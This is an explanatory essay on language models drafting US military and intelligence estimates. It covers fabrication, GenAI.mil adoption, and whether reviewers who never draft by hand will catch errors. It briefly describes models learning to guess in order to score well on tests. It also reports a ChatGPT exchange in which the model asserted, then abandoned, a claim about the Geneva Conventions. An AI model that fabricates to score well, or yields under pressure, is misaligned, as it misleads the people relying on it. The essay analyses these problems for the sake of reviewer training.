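# AI Drafting and the Loss of Independent Expertise in Military and Intelligence Reviewers

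## Who writes and who checks military estimates

Military staffs and intelligence agencies condense large numbers of reports into short written judgments, and commanders and policymakers usually act on those judgments without seeing the reports. Since December 2025, the United States has given the people who write these judgments access to language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. A model can produce a passable first draft in seconds, which a person then checks. But someone who has never written such a judgment without AI may lack the knowledge to notice when the model has made something up.

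### What the documents contain

An estimate is a staff officer's or analyst's reasoned judgment of a situation, such as what an enemy can do or how long supplies will last. In the US Army, each section of a staff (intelligence, operations, logistics and so on) keeps a running estimate, which its officers update throughout the operation. It records the facts, the assumptions made where facts are unknown, the state of friendly forces, the enemy's activities and capabilities, and relevant information about the civilian population. It ends with conclusions and recommendations. The commander uses it to judge whether the present operation is going as intended and whether the staff can support the next one.

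Suppose a brigade holds 600,000 litres of fuel, burns 200,000 a day and expects its next convoy in four days. The logistics officer estimates that the brigade will run out of fuel a day before the convoy arrives. The arithmetic is simple, and the only judgment is in estimating the burn rate, which depends on the ground, the weather, how long crews leave their engines idling, and whether a planning figure from a manual fits this unit.

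An intelligence estimate assesses the enemy's situation and what the enemy might do. The traditional Army form has five parts: the mission, the area of operations, the enemy's present situation, the enemy's capabilities, and conclusions about what the enemy will most probably do and which of its possible actions would do the most harm. Estimates for national leaders open with "key judgments", a few sentences that give the main findings and the analysts' confidence in them, and many readers read only this part.

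A military intelligence summary condenses many reports for someone who will not read them. It usually covers a fixed period, often a day, and describes what the enemy did and where, which units have newly appeared, and what the activity seems to mean. Leaving out a crucial report can do as much harm as getting a fact wrong, and the reader cannot tell from the summary that it is missing.

In *AI and Expertise*, William Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, argues that decisionmakers delegate observation and interpretation to an intelligence service because a policymaker cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations and a military planner cannot go and look at the enemy's missiles. The final reader is therefore badly placed to catch a mistake, so the people who handle the estimate earlier have to do it.

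### One draft on its way to a commander

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an enemy armoured brigade has halted on the far side of a river, and a division's commander wants to know whether it can cross within three days. A lieutenant or junior enlisted analyst in the division's intelligence section reads the drone imagery, intercepts and patrol reports, and writes that the enemy can cross at either of two sites but has bridging equipment for only one.

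Several reviewers check a draft before it goes to a commander or policymaker. The first is typically a senior sergeant or a warrant officer, a technical specialist who may have studied this kind of enemy for fifteen years. This reviewer asks the hardest questions, such as which report mentions the bridging company and how old the image is. Next, the captain or major who runs the analysis team mainly checks whether the conclusions follow and whether the draft separates what a source reported from what the author inferred. The division's senior intelligence officer, a lieutenant colonel, compares the draft with the enemy's habits and the view from higher headquarters, then takes responsibility for it. Operations and logistics officers challenge it in planning sessions because their own plans depend on it. The chief of staff shortens it, and the commander gets a page or a ten-minute briefing.

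The CIA has different ranks but a similar review process. An analyst's draft goes to a first-line manager, usually a former analyst, then to colleagues on related subjects, who must agree with it or record a dissent, and then to more senior managers and editors. Written standards bind everyone involved and require analysts to describe how good their sources are, express uncertainty, and separate evidence from assumption. Gerald McMahon asked in the Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* in June 2024 how AI tools would affect analysts' ability to meet those standards.

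Each reader along this chain tends to be further from the evidence than the one before and to have less time. The system still works because reviewers can send questions back to the author, who has read the sources and can answer them. AI drafting makes this check less reliable. In ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*, Suitor, an engineer at a firm that helps agencies adopt AI, points out that an analyst who pastes the body of a report into a model for synthesis knows what was left out, but the reviewer does not. Suitor has a commercial interest in better record-keeping tools, but his point holds regardless. If the model chose which of forty reports to use, the analyst may not know what was left out either.

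### Today's drafters are the reviewers of the 2030s

Armed forces mostly cannot hire experienced managers from outside the way companies can. They recruit at the bottom and promote from within, with exceptions for doctors, lawyers, chaplains and, lately, a few technologists. An American officer usually becomes a major after about ten years and a lieutenant colonel after about sixteen. If the lieutenant who wrote about the river crossing stays and does well, she will be checking other lieutenants' drafts in ten to fifteen years. Intelligence agencies are less strict and also hire people in mid-career, but most managers who review analysis rose through the ranks by writing it.

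Nearly everyone reviewing AI drafts in 2026 learned the work before the tools existed. If they catch a model's errors well, that is very little evidence of how well reviewers who have not spent a decade writing their own estimates will do. Any harm would surface in the late 2030s, when an army short of competent majors could not hire them from outside.

### Why language models fabricate

A fabrication is a statement, source or figure in a model's draft that nothing in the evidence supports. Engineers and journalists usually say "hallucination".

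The cause is how the models work. A language model assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next in a text, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats. Its developers train it by adjusting it until its predictions fit an enormous body of human writing. This procedure does not distinguish true continuations from ones that only resemble them. When a fact appears thousands of times in the training text, the likely answer is also the true one. But the training text does not contain the number of bridging vehicles a particular enemy regiment has this week. The model still has a probability for every possible next word, so it can still produce a number, in the right unit and the right official tone.

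Further training reduces the problem but does not remove it, partly because of how developers score models. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so a model tuned to do well on such tests learns to guess. Penalising wrong answers discourages guessing but does not teach the model the missing fact.

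The most common way to reduce a model's factual errors is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first finds documents relevant to the question and gives them to the model along with it. This helps a good deal when the documents contain the answer, but the model can still merge two reports into one event, attach a figure to the wrong unit, or repeat a document's errors.

### What the Pentagon and the CIA have fielded

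The Defense Department, which a 2025 executive order rebranded the Department of War, opened a portal called GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025. The portal gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models, beginning with Google's Gemini for Government. In its launch announcement, the War Department (2025) promised free training and said that checking answers against Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". The announcement gave no error rate with or without these checks.

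Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, sent officials a memo the same day telling them to "login, learn it, and incorporate it into your workflows immediately". BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* describes a rollout without training or technical guidance, despite what the announcement had promised. Early users liked the tool for memos, slides and award packages. Some worried about fabrications, and some thought the tool's reliance on stored Google results might make that problem worse.

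Adoption was fast, but officials disagree on the number of daily users. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that the department had only 80,000 AI users the previous December, and DefenseScoop (2026) quoted him as saying that 1.5 million people were now using AI "every day". His colleague James Mazol contradicted this on 22 September. According to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026), Mazol said that 1.7 million of 3 million personnel had used the platform at all, and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI pretty much every day. Michael probably counted everyone who had ever logged in as a daily user.

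Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026) published *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, a headline attributed to a top official. That weekly figure is higher than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the platform, so either the officials were counting different things or Mazol's total was out of date. The second is quite possible, since ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* gave "over 1.7 million" for the end of August. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* repeated the 1.7 million in November 2026 without a new count. The safest reading is that more than half the department had tried the platform by the autumn of 2026 and that about one person in six relied on it daily.

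To speed up adoption of GenAI.mil, the department also set up a GenAI.mil Task Force in May 2026, a 180-day pilot led by two captains, Ryan Hetrick of the Army and Anthony McHugh of the Air Force. The task force places technical experts inside operational units, as reported by Collins (2026) in *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption*. By July its members had worked with the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps at Fort Bragg. Hetrick said in November that an agent (a model set up to carry out a task in several steps) had cut one cyber workflow at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. Another agent, built for the federal task force on the football World Cup, cut the time for spot reports, the brief first accounts of an event, from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*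 reports both time savings, but Hetrick gave no figure for accuracy.

The department's favourite success story has the same gap. Jacob Glassman, a senior Pentagon science official, told a short-handed team to use GenAI.mil for a report it owed to Congress. He recalls in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) that the team came back a week later and called the result the best report it had written in five years. The team may have been right, but it was judging its own work, and it could compare the report with earlier ones only because it had written those itself.

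*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 the portal gained ChatGPT Mil, a military version of OpenAI's ChatGPT, along with the Grok model. The Department of War described ChatGPT Mil as a tool for document-heavy unclassified work, including planning and logistics. ExecutiveGov's list of possible uses included reconciling supply updates and drafting transport requirements, which is close to the work of keeping a logistics officer's running estimate.

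For now, all of this is limited to sensitive but unclassified material. Most intelligence estimates of a real enemy are on classified networks, so the user counts are weak evidence of how many of those estimates a model has drafted. Mazol said the department would also extend the most advanced commercial models to its secret and top-secret networks.

On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and that in the coming years it would build AI "coworkers" into analysts' software. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes him as saying that these will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said, and humans would stay in the process. By September he was saying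 that the agency was already putting advanced models into officers' hands, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*. His assurance assumes that analysts can hand over the drafting of a key judgment and still do the thinking themselves. That may well be true for an analyst with twenty years' experience, but it is much less obvious for one in her first year, who may only find out what she thinks by trying to write it down.

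### The four-step argument

The worry about future reviewers comes to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Catching fabrications takes knowledge that the draft does not supply.
2. People gain that knowledge mostly by producing estimates and summaries themselves.
3. Juniors who start from AI drafts gain less of it.
4. Nothing later in a career makes up the shortfall.

Therefore future reviewers will miss fabrications that today's reviewers catch.

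The knowledge in the first premise is independent expertise, meaning what a reviewer knows apart from the draft and can use to judge it. In the fuel estimate, if a model had invented a burn rate of 150,000 litres a day, the brigade's stock would appear to last exactly until the convoy arrived. The arithmetic would be correct and the prose clear, so only a reader who knew roughly how much fuel such a brigade burns, or knew to look it up, would object.

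The argument needs all four premises. The second depends on the word "mostly", because officers also learn from exercises, reading and superiors who correct them, and if those taught them enough, AI drafting would do little harm. The third does not follow from the second, since a junior who takes apart a model's draft line by line may learn as much as one who starts from a blank page. The fourth is the easiest to overlook, but it is needed because staff college or a hard deployment later in a career might make up for what a lieutenant missed.

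The complaint is also narrower than it may sound. It concerns people who never gain a skill, not experienced officers who lose one through lack of use or reviewers who could have caught an error but didn't look. It also rests on the assumption that models will still fabricate in the late 2030s. If they do so far less often by then, a reviewer who knows less than today's lieutenant colonel might let fewer fabrications through in total, while catching a smaller share of those that reach her.

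## Losing a skill, never gaining it, and learning it wrongly

The fear that supervisors will lack the skills of the generation before them is much older than language models. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised it about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers had automated the plants' ordinary running and left a human operator to watch the controls and take over when something went wrong. Bainbridge argued that taking over required skills that operators gained by running a plant by hand, as the operators of the time had done in earlier years. She reported "some concern" that the automated systems were "riding on their skills", and that nobody could expect later operators to have them.

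Bainbridge argued that people retrieve knowledge more easily the more often they use it, so an operator who only watches gradually loses what he knew. She also argued that people develop knowledge of how a plant behaves only by using it and finding out whether it worked, so an operator who has only ever watched never acquires it. She doubted that lectures could fill the gap, because she thought that without practical exercises people would probably not understand or remember much of what they heard.

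This was a prediction, and Bainbridge gave no data on the later operators. She did have research showing that an experienced operator moved a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few adjustments, while a beginner's output swung above and below the target. The beginner can see that swing on a gauge, but a lieutenant who accepts a made-up fuel figure may never find out, because the commander might change the plan or the convoy might arrive early. If the knowledge comes from feedback, officers learn little of it from staff work, with or without AI, which is also a reason to doubt that unaided drafting taught earlier officers quite as much as they remember.

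### Terms that people run together

The current terms come largely from medicine. Berzin and Topol (2025) use deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling together in *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, a short article in *The Lancet*, and later medical writers have kept all three.

Deskilling means losing a skill through lack of use. In an older sense, it means that a job comes to require less skill, whether or not the worker loses any. Bainbridge called a job "deskilled" when automation reduced it to monitoring. Some writers use both senses without distinguishing them. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) defines deskilling as a reduction in the skill that a task requires, and in the next sentence as the gradual erosion of clinical reasoning. A chatbot can quickly deskill the job of writing spot reports by letting anyone produce one, even if every sergeant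 in the unit can still write one by hand. Only the loss of a person's own skill affects whether future reviewers will catch fabrications.

Never-skilling means never gaining a skill because a tool did the work during training. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali and colleagues, 2025) calls it "upskilling inhibition". It does harm only if somebody will need the missing skill. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, repeats an example from Ke and colleagues: surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became widespread never learned to operate without it, and do not need to. The example is imperfect, because surgeons sometimes have to abandon a keyhole operation and open the patient up. A lieutenant probably does not need to be able to draw a map overlay in grease pencil. Whether a lieutenant needs to be able to write an estimate depends on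 whether checking estimates takes the same knowledge, as the first two premises of the four-step argument assert. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes another possibility, "restructuring", in which a doctor's competence shifts from memorising facts to checking and adjusting a machine's output. If lieutenants can become good at checking and adjusting estimates without ever having drafted them, the argument fails.

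Mis-skilling means learning wrong facts or habits from a tool's errors. The person gains beliefs, some of them false, and the process feels like learning.

Cognitive offloading and automation complacency often appear in the same discussions, but neither is a gap in knowledge. Cognitive offloading is handing mental work to a tool. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) gives recall, synthesis and ranking as examples. Everyone who uses a calculator offloads, usually without harm. Tsim and colleagues say the same of a trainee doctor who has mastered the discharge summary (the account of a patient's hospital stay) and lets AI format it. If the trainee also lets AI do the clinical reasoning in the summary, she may give up practice that she still needs. Automation complacency is failing to check a machine's output despite having the skill to do so.

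### How the failures arise

Tsim and colleagues, who offer the most detailed account of the mechanisms, sort a trainee's tasks by how much she already knows. AI may do tasks she knows nothing about, but it should only help with tasks she half understands, leaving the reasoning to her. Once she knows a task well, she can direct the AI and judge its output. Tsim and colleagues also reserve some tasks for human teachers, either because they need human judgment or because the trainee would lose too much by skipping the practice.

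Harm follows when a reviewer misjudges her own skill level. If she can partly do a task but hands all of it to AI, she skips the struggle that would have taught her to do it, which leads to never-skilling. The same happens if she rightly leaves a task to AI at first but never takes it back as she learns more. Overconfidence leads to mis-skilling, because she directs and tries to check the AI on a subject she only half understands, and she misses its plausible errors. Passive reading can also cause mis-skilling, even when she has judged her level correctly. Deskilling happens when someone who once directed the tool comes to rely on it.

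Tsim and colleagues acknowledge that little of this has been tested, including their own scheme. They find direct clinical evidence for deskilling in a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies and evidence for mis-skilling in a randomised trial, but no direct evidence for never-skilling in clinical trainees. In the mis-skilling trial, by Teng and colleagues, medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than they did with no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched their accuracy. Strictly, though, mis-skilling requires that a student carry the error over to later patients, and an explanation can mislead her once without that happening. The four-step argument is about never-skilling, which has the least evidence of the three, perhaps partly because few people have yet gone through their whole training with these tools.

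### Four people and one unaided test

Suppose four people each get forty reports and a map, and have half a day to estimate, without AI, whether an enemy brigade can cross a river within three days.

A colonel who last drafted an estimate twelve years ago would probably be slow at first, and he might forget to ask when the bridging company last moved. Greengrass predicts that disuse first shows up as confusion between similar cases, often in favour of the more familiar one, so the colonel might assume the enemy has the bridging equipment he remembers from his days as a captain. This kind of deskilling is largely reversible with practice, because people tend to relearn forgotten material faster than they learned it the first time. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, and writing one estimate a month might serve the same purpose for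 a colonel. Promotion, rather than AI, took him away from drafting, as it always has with colonels. Armies could accept this partly because he went on questioning other people's drafts, which kept much of his knowledge in use.

The lieutenant who has never drafted an estimate would also do badly, and her paper might look much like the colonel's. Greengrass notes that severe deskilling and never-skilling can be indistinguishable on a single unaided test. To tell them apart, an instructor would have to let both officers practise for a few weeks and then retest them. The colonel should recover quickly, while the lieutenant should improve at a beginner's pace. Greengrass derives this prediction from research on memory, and it has not yet been tested on doctors, let alone officers.

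A refresher course would help the colonel but not her, because she has no skill to refresh. She needs to write estimates from scratch under someone who corrects them. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, which applies lessons from aviation to medicine, suggests that hospitals should perhaps restrict trainees' access to AI until they have basic competence. Her problem would also be harder for an army to notice. The colonel's superiors can compare his writing with his earlier work, but hers would show no decline because she never had the skill.

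The third person is an analyst who has spent a year reading AI summaries about one enemy division. Several summaries linked a report of fuel moving forward to an unrelated attack two days later, and she now believes that the division always moves fuel forward two days before it attacks. On the test she would write quickly and confidently. She might get the best mark of the four if fuel has no bearing on the river crossing, but if it does, she might promise the commander two days' warning that he will not get. An ordinary test reveals mis-skilling only by luck, so an examiner has to include cases that contradict what the summaries taught.

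Practice alone could make an analyst worse if she has learned a false pattern, since she would be rehearsing it. Someone has to take her back to the original reports, show her where the pattern came from, and then give her cases where it fails. Tsim and colleagues draw on research suggesting that it is harder to unlearn a wrong idea than to learn the right one from scratch. Her colleagues may be no help if they read the same AI summaries. The CIA's rule that colleagues must agree or dissent guards against one person's mistake much better than against a mistake a whole office picked up from one model.

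The fourth is a major who signs drafts without reading them. He would write an excellent estimate himself, so the test would not reveal the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review of earlier studies, concluded that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice or training does not remove it. Another course in writing estimates would therefore waste the major's time. He needs fewer drafts or more time for each, and perhaps a check that he has read them.

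Such a check is hard to design. Bainbridge observed that plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, and that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The reviewer could likewise tick a box marked "sources verified" without checking the sources. His superiors could plant false statements in some drafts to see whether he finds them. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it, but a little distrust is probably good in a reviewer of AI drafts.

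People can move between these categories or belong to several at once. If the major keeps signing for ten years, he will become deskilled too, and he won't have the colonel's years of questioning drafts to slow the loss. Greengrass notes that a senior doctor who meets an unfamiliar condition is in the position of a novice again. Similarly, an analyst with twenty years on Russian armour who moves to Chinese naval logistics and works from AI drafts from the start may never properly learn the new subject, and her seniority would make the gap hard to see. Greengrass suspects, though this too is untested, that the risk is greatest in such cases, because people seek the most help with unfamiliar problems, which would also teach them the most.

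### Why output figures do not show the problem

Few offices run tests like this. Most record how much their people produce, how fast, and how often a draft comes back for correction. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that such records, and the usage logs that AI companies publish, leave a "stock–formation gap". These records and logs show how people use the ability they already have (the stock) but very little about how they gain it (formation).

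Fan writes Y for the immediate output, such as a finished essay or estimate, and K for unaided ability. To measure K, a researcher takes the tool away and tests the person, including after a delay and on unfamiliar problems. If K₀ is a person's unaided ability at the start and K₁ her unaided ability after a period of AI use, then what she has gained is

ΔK = K₁ − K₀.

Performance with AI (Y) can rise while a person's own knowledge (K) stays the same or falls. In one trial that Fan reviews, by Yizhou Fan and colleagues, students wrote better essays with ChatGPT but gained no detectable extra knowledge. In another, software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI did worse on a later quiz. Other trials found that AI help raised unaided scores, so K can move in either direction when Y rises.

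Suppose two lieutenants each score 40 out of 100 on an unaided test when they arrive. After two years, the one who drafted by hand scores 70, and the one who started from AI drafts scores 45. But the second has been submitting estimates worth 85, because the model does much of the work, while the first's estimates are worth 75. A supervisor who sees only the finished estimates will prefer the second lieutenant, and her current estimates are in fact better. A test that looked only for decline would also pass her, since her unaided score rose by 5 points (ΔK = +5). Her 25-point shortfall appears only when someone compares her with a lieutenant who drafted by hand.

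Error counts can mislead in a similar way, because an office that knows only how many errors its reviewers caught cannot tell whether a drop comes from better drafts or worse reviewers. Suppose a hundred drafts contain 20 fabrications and the reviewers catch 15. A few years later the models have improved and a hundred drafts contain 10, but the reviewers know less and catch 5. Reported errors have fallen by two thirds, yet 5 fabrications still reach the commander, as many as before the model improved.

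Pentagon officials' figures for GenAI.mil, such as the number of users and the hours saved, describe use and output, so they are no evidence either way about skill formation. Fan does not claim that AI is eroding skills across the population, only that existing measurement cannot determine whether it is. Fan's analysis of 670 American occupations found average AI exposure of 12 to 13 per cent in those that call for at least a bachelor's degree, and below 1 per cent in those that need little preparation. The data come from one company's assistant and describe occupations, not individuals. A new intelligence lieutenant has a degree and a skilled job, so in such data she would look like someone using an established skill, even though she is only beginning to form one.

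To close the gap, Fan proposes linking people's records of AI use, with their consent, to later unaided tests, and randomly assigning them to tools that give answers, hints or feedback on their own attempts. Fan suggests planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, which would take thousands of participants. An army is unusually well placed to conduct such a study because it keeps people for years, runs the software and can order them to sit an exam. But Fan wants participation to be voluntary and the results kept out of high-stakes decisions about individuals. Greengrass wants similar protection for doctors, who may hide their doubts if they expect the record to count against them. A lieutenant who thinks a promotion board might see her logs has good reason to hide her doubts too.

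## What a reviewer must know to catch a fabrication

The four-step argument starts from the premise that catching fabrications takes knowledge that the draft does not supply. This is true of some fabrications but not others, depending on which kind of check exposes them. If a draft cites a report, for example, a clerk with the right access can look for it as well as a colonel can.

A reviewer can check a claim by tracing, judging or reworking it. Tracing means checking whether the cited source exists and supports the claim. Judging means comparing the claim with what the reviewer already knows, which takes seconds. Reworking means making the estimate again from the evidence and comparing the results, which can take as long as writing the original. In practice, reviewers combine these methods. If a figure looks odd, the reviewer opens the source, and if the source doesn't settle the matter,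 she does the calculation herself. But a person can be good at tracing and bad at judging and reworking, and this might be true of someone who has only ever corrected AI drafts.

### A summary with four faults

Suppose that the enemy brigade from the earlier example is still halted on the far side of the river, and the division's intelligence section holds forty reports from the past day. At 6 a.m. a model reads them and drafts a summary for the commander:

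> The enemy's tracked bridging company left its depot at 2 a.m. (intercept 11) and reached the river at 5 a.m. (patrol report 6), a road march of 240 km. It carries 100 m of floating bridge (imagery report 9), enough to span the river at the northern site, where it is 180 m wide (terrain report 2). A captured engineer said that the crossing would begin this morning (interrogation report 4).

Every sentence in the draft has a citation, and the tone is right. A commander who believed it would probably move his reserve to the northern site at once.

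Interrogation report 4 does not exist. The section holds three interrogation reports, and none mentions a crossing. Tracing finds this in a minute, and the reviewer needs only access to the files. Judging would probably miss it, because captured engineers do say things like that, and a model invents what such reports usually contain. Reworking would also find it, since a reviewer who read all forty reports would never come across the prisoner, but it would take much longer than tracing.

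The march is harder to catch because both reports cited for it are real. Intercept 11 records an order to the company to leave at 2 a.m., and patrol report 6 records tracked engineer vehicles arriving at the river at 5 a.m. A careful tracer might notice that the patrol never named the unit, but a hurried one would tick both citations and move on. Judging whether the march is possible catches the error. Suppose that tracked bridging vehicles average 30 km/h on a road. The 240 km march then takes 8 hours, so the company cannot arrive before 10 a.m. To arrive by 5 a.m., it would have had to average 80 km/h in the dark. An officer who has moved a column like this would see the problem without doing the division. The model has joined reports about two different units into one event, and an experienced reviewer would want to know whose engineers are already at the river.

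The reviewer needs to know only one speed to catch the fabrication, and she could look it up. But she won't look it up unless she doubts the march, and nothing in the draft would make her doubt it.

The conclusion about the bridge rests on two correct figures with correct citations, so tracing the citations only confirms the figures. The reviewer has to rework the calculation to find the bad inference, because a 100 m bridge leaves 80 m of open water. Subtraction is enough here because both figures appear in the same sentence. In a ten-page estimate they might be six pages apart, and the reviewer would have to know that they belong together.

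Correcting the draft takes more knowledge than finding the gap. A novice who noticed the gap would probably write that the enemy cannot cross at the northern site. But bridging units can usually join their sections into rafts and ferry tanks over a few at a time, and a second company could bring more bridge. The better correction is that the enemy can cross there, but only slowly. A commander who reads "cannot" might leave that bank almost unguarded, so the novice's correction could do more harm than the model's mistake.

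The last fault is that the model left out a drone image, taken at 5 a.m., of the bridging company refuelling 150 km from the river. This is not strictly a fabrication, since the model invented nothing, but the image would have exposed one. A reviewer cannot find the omission by tracing, which covers only the sources the draft cites. She can find it by reworking, but only if she starts from all forty reports and not just the five in the draft.

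Judging whether a claim is plausible can help a reviewer notice missing evidence. In three hours at 30 km/h, the company would have covered 90 km of its 240 km march, leaving it 150 km short, so a reviewer who doubted the march would know which stretch of road to ask about. A sergeant who knew that the division's drones photograph that road every dawn might notice that the picture was missing even if she believed the march had happened. She would have learned about the photographs by working in the section, as no manual mentions them.

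The summary is invented, with one fault for each purpose, and it does not show how often real drafts contain each kind of fault. This affects how seriously to take the objection that follows.

### Does tracing make expertise unnecessary?

Catching an invented source takes access and patience rather than expertise. A program can compare every citation in a draft with the staff section's database in a few seconds. If most fabrications in military drafts are invented sources, an army could catch most of them this way, and it would matter much less whether its majors had ever written an estimate. The Pentagon's launch announcement for GenAI.mil gave no error rate or breakdown of errors by type, so outsiders can't tell what share of fabrications are invented sources.

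Tracing does not help with the march, the bridge or the missing photograph, and it also fails when the reviewer cannot open the source, which is common in intelligence work. A summary that reaches a division from a higher headquarters may rest on intercepts that the division's reviewers have no clearance to read. An ally may share a conclusion but withhold the report behind it, and a forward headquarters may lose its connection. Without the source, the reviewer can check the claim only against her own knowledge, which leaves her almost as badly placed as the commander.

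Time limits tracing as well. The World Cup agent mentioned earlier saves about 18.5 minutes on each spot report. If a report contains ten claims and each takes two minutes to trace, tracing them all takes 20 minutes, which is more than the agent saved. A reviewer under pressure will therefore trace a few claims and trust the rest. If one claim is wrong and she has time to trace three at random, she has a three in ten chance of checking the wrong one. If the march strikes her as strange, she will check that claim first. Tracing therefore also works better when the reviewer can judge which claims are suspect.

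A more troublesome objection is that armies can write down much of what reviewers do when they judge a draft. A checklist could require someone to divide distance by time for every reported march and to compare every bridge with the river it crosses. A second model could work through the checklist and search all forty reports for anything that contradicts the draft. It might well find the drone image more reliably than most captains reviewing the draft at six in the morning.

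This does weaken the first premise, because not every reviewer has to memorize march speeds. But a checklist covers only the faults its writers foresaw, and they needed that knowledge to foresee them. Somebody also has to decide what a contradiction means. Suppose the second model finds that the patrol reported engineer vehicles at the river, while the drone showed the bridging company 150 km away. One could be wrong, or both could be right about different units. To weigh them, a reviewer needs to know how often patrols mistake one tracked vehicle for another at night. Otherwise, she can only guess.

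The premise therefore needs to be narrower than the one that opens the argument. Once software has removed the invented sources, catching the remaining fabrications takes knowledge that the draft does not supply. These will also tend to be harder to catch, and a reviewer used to clean citations may be less ready for them.

### Wrong advice misleads experts too

Wrong AI advice can mislead experienced people as well as beginners. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study of how competitive programmers build skill, reviews research on how AI advice affects people. Jussupow and colleagues reported in 2021 that wrong AI advice led both novice physicians and experienced radiologists to more wrong diagnoses than no advice did, often because they monitored their own reasoning or the system poorly. These findings complicate the four-step argument, because if knowledge is what catches errors,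 experienced people should resist wrong advice better than beginners do.

The radiologists made fewer mistakes without the advice, so they evidently knew enough to get some of those cases right, and the advice stopped them from using what they knew. In the trial by Teng and colleagues, misleading explanations had the same effect on medical students, who knew much less to begin with, and lowered their accuracy.

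Expertise is therefore not enough to catch a machine's errors. This fits what Parasuraman and Manzey concluded about automation complacency. The four-step argument does not require experts to catch every error, only more than novices do. If wrong advice fooled both groups equally often, a generation of reviewers who knew less would do an army little harm. Yao gives the direction of the effect for both groups but no error rates, so whether experts catch more remains an open question.

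Another study in the same review gives a better reason to think that knowledge helps. Abdel-Karim and colleagues found in 2023 that physicians reflected more critically when a system's output conflicted with their own assessment, and more shallowly when it agreed. The output can conflict with a physician's assessment only if she has made one. Similarly, a reviewer who has thought about where the bridging company ought to be at 5 a.m. will stop if the draft puts it somewhere else, while one who has no idea will read on. Applying the finding to staff officers is an inference, but the mechanism does not seem specific to medicine.

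It also means the order of work matters. A sergeant who reads the draft before forming a view may think 5 a.m. sounds about right, when she would have said 10 a.m. if asked first. An expert who shares the draft's error will examine it less closely than she should. The colonel in the earlier example, who remembered the enemy's bridging equipment from his days as a captain, would be at risk of this if the model had learned from documents from the same period.

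Experienced professionals also do badly when they rely on a model that can't do the task. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task beyond GPT-4's abilities, and those who used the model were 19 per cent less likely to produce a correct solution than those who worked without it. Shaw and Nave found in 2026 that people adopted AI suggestions with little scrutiny and felt more confident even after the AI had erred. This is a problem for a review chain because first-line reviewers often use the author's confidence as a sign of where to look for errors.

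The review chain is also weaker if every reviewer reads the same AI draft. Fügener and colleagues found in 2021 that AI advice made people's answers converge. Each person became more accurate, but people lost some of the knowledge that the AI lacked, so groups that worked with AI did far worse than groups without it. Military review relies on the sergeant, the team chief and the logistics officer knowing different things. Suppose each would miss a given fabrication half the time. If they miss it independently, it gets past all three one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½). If the draft has led them to think about the problem in the same way, it may get past all three nearly half the time. An army could therefore lose most of the benefit of having three reviewers even if each remained as knowledgeable as ever.

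The people in these studies were mostly solving a problem with advice at hand, whereas a reviewer's job is to look for faults. She might therefore be more suspicious than a consultant, or she might be less suspicious by her twentieth draft of the day. It would take an experiment on officers to find out.

In *A Guide to Collaborating With AI in the Military Classroom*, Matthew Woessner (2025) recalls that his students at the Army War College readily questioned their classmates' views but deferred to AI on controversial issues. War College students are mostly lieutenant colonels and colonels with some twenty years of service. This is one teacher's impression, and the issues may have been moral or political ones on which the officers had no special expertise.

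### A professor corrects a chatbot on the Geneva Conventions

Woessner argues that students must master reading, writing, research and reasoning without AI before they can work well with it. James Lacey of Marine Corps University, whom he criticises as too permissive, concedes that critical thinking needs foundational knowledge. Woessner's main example is a long exchange with ChatGPT about whether it was moral to drop atomic bombs on Japan.

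ChatGPT claimed that the Geneva Convention had obliged the United States to protect civilians whatever the other side did. Woessner then asked, more narrowly, whether one side must still abide by the convention if the other discards it and deliberately murders millions of civilians. ChatGPT answered that it must. When he objected based on the text, ChatGPT appealed to what the convention's drafters had intended, but it eventually agreed that gross violations by one party change the obligations of the others. He concludes that getting ChatGPT to agree took a lot of work "even for a seasoned academic", and that students would have little chance of doing so.

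He relied on Article 2, which he read as requiring new parties to accept and apply the convention before it protects them, and on Article 4, which he read as excluding the nationals of any state that the convention does not bind. He found it absurd that a state that stayed out would get no protection, while one that joined and immediately began using mustard gas and torturing prisoners would be protected.

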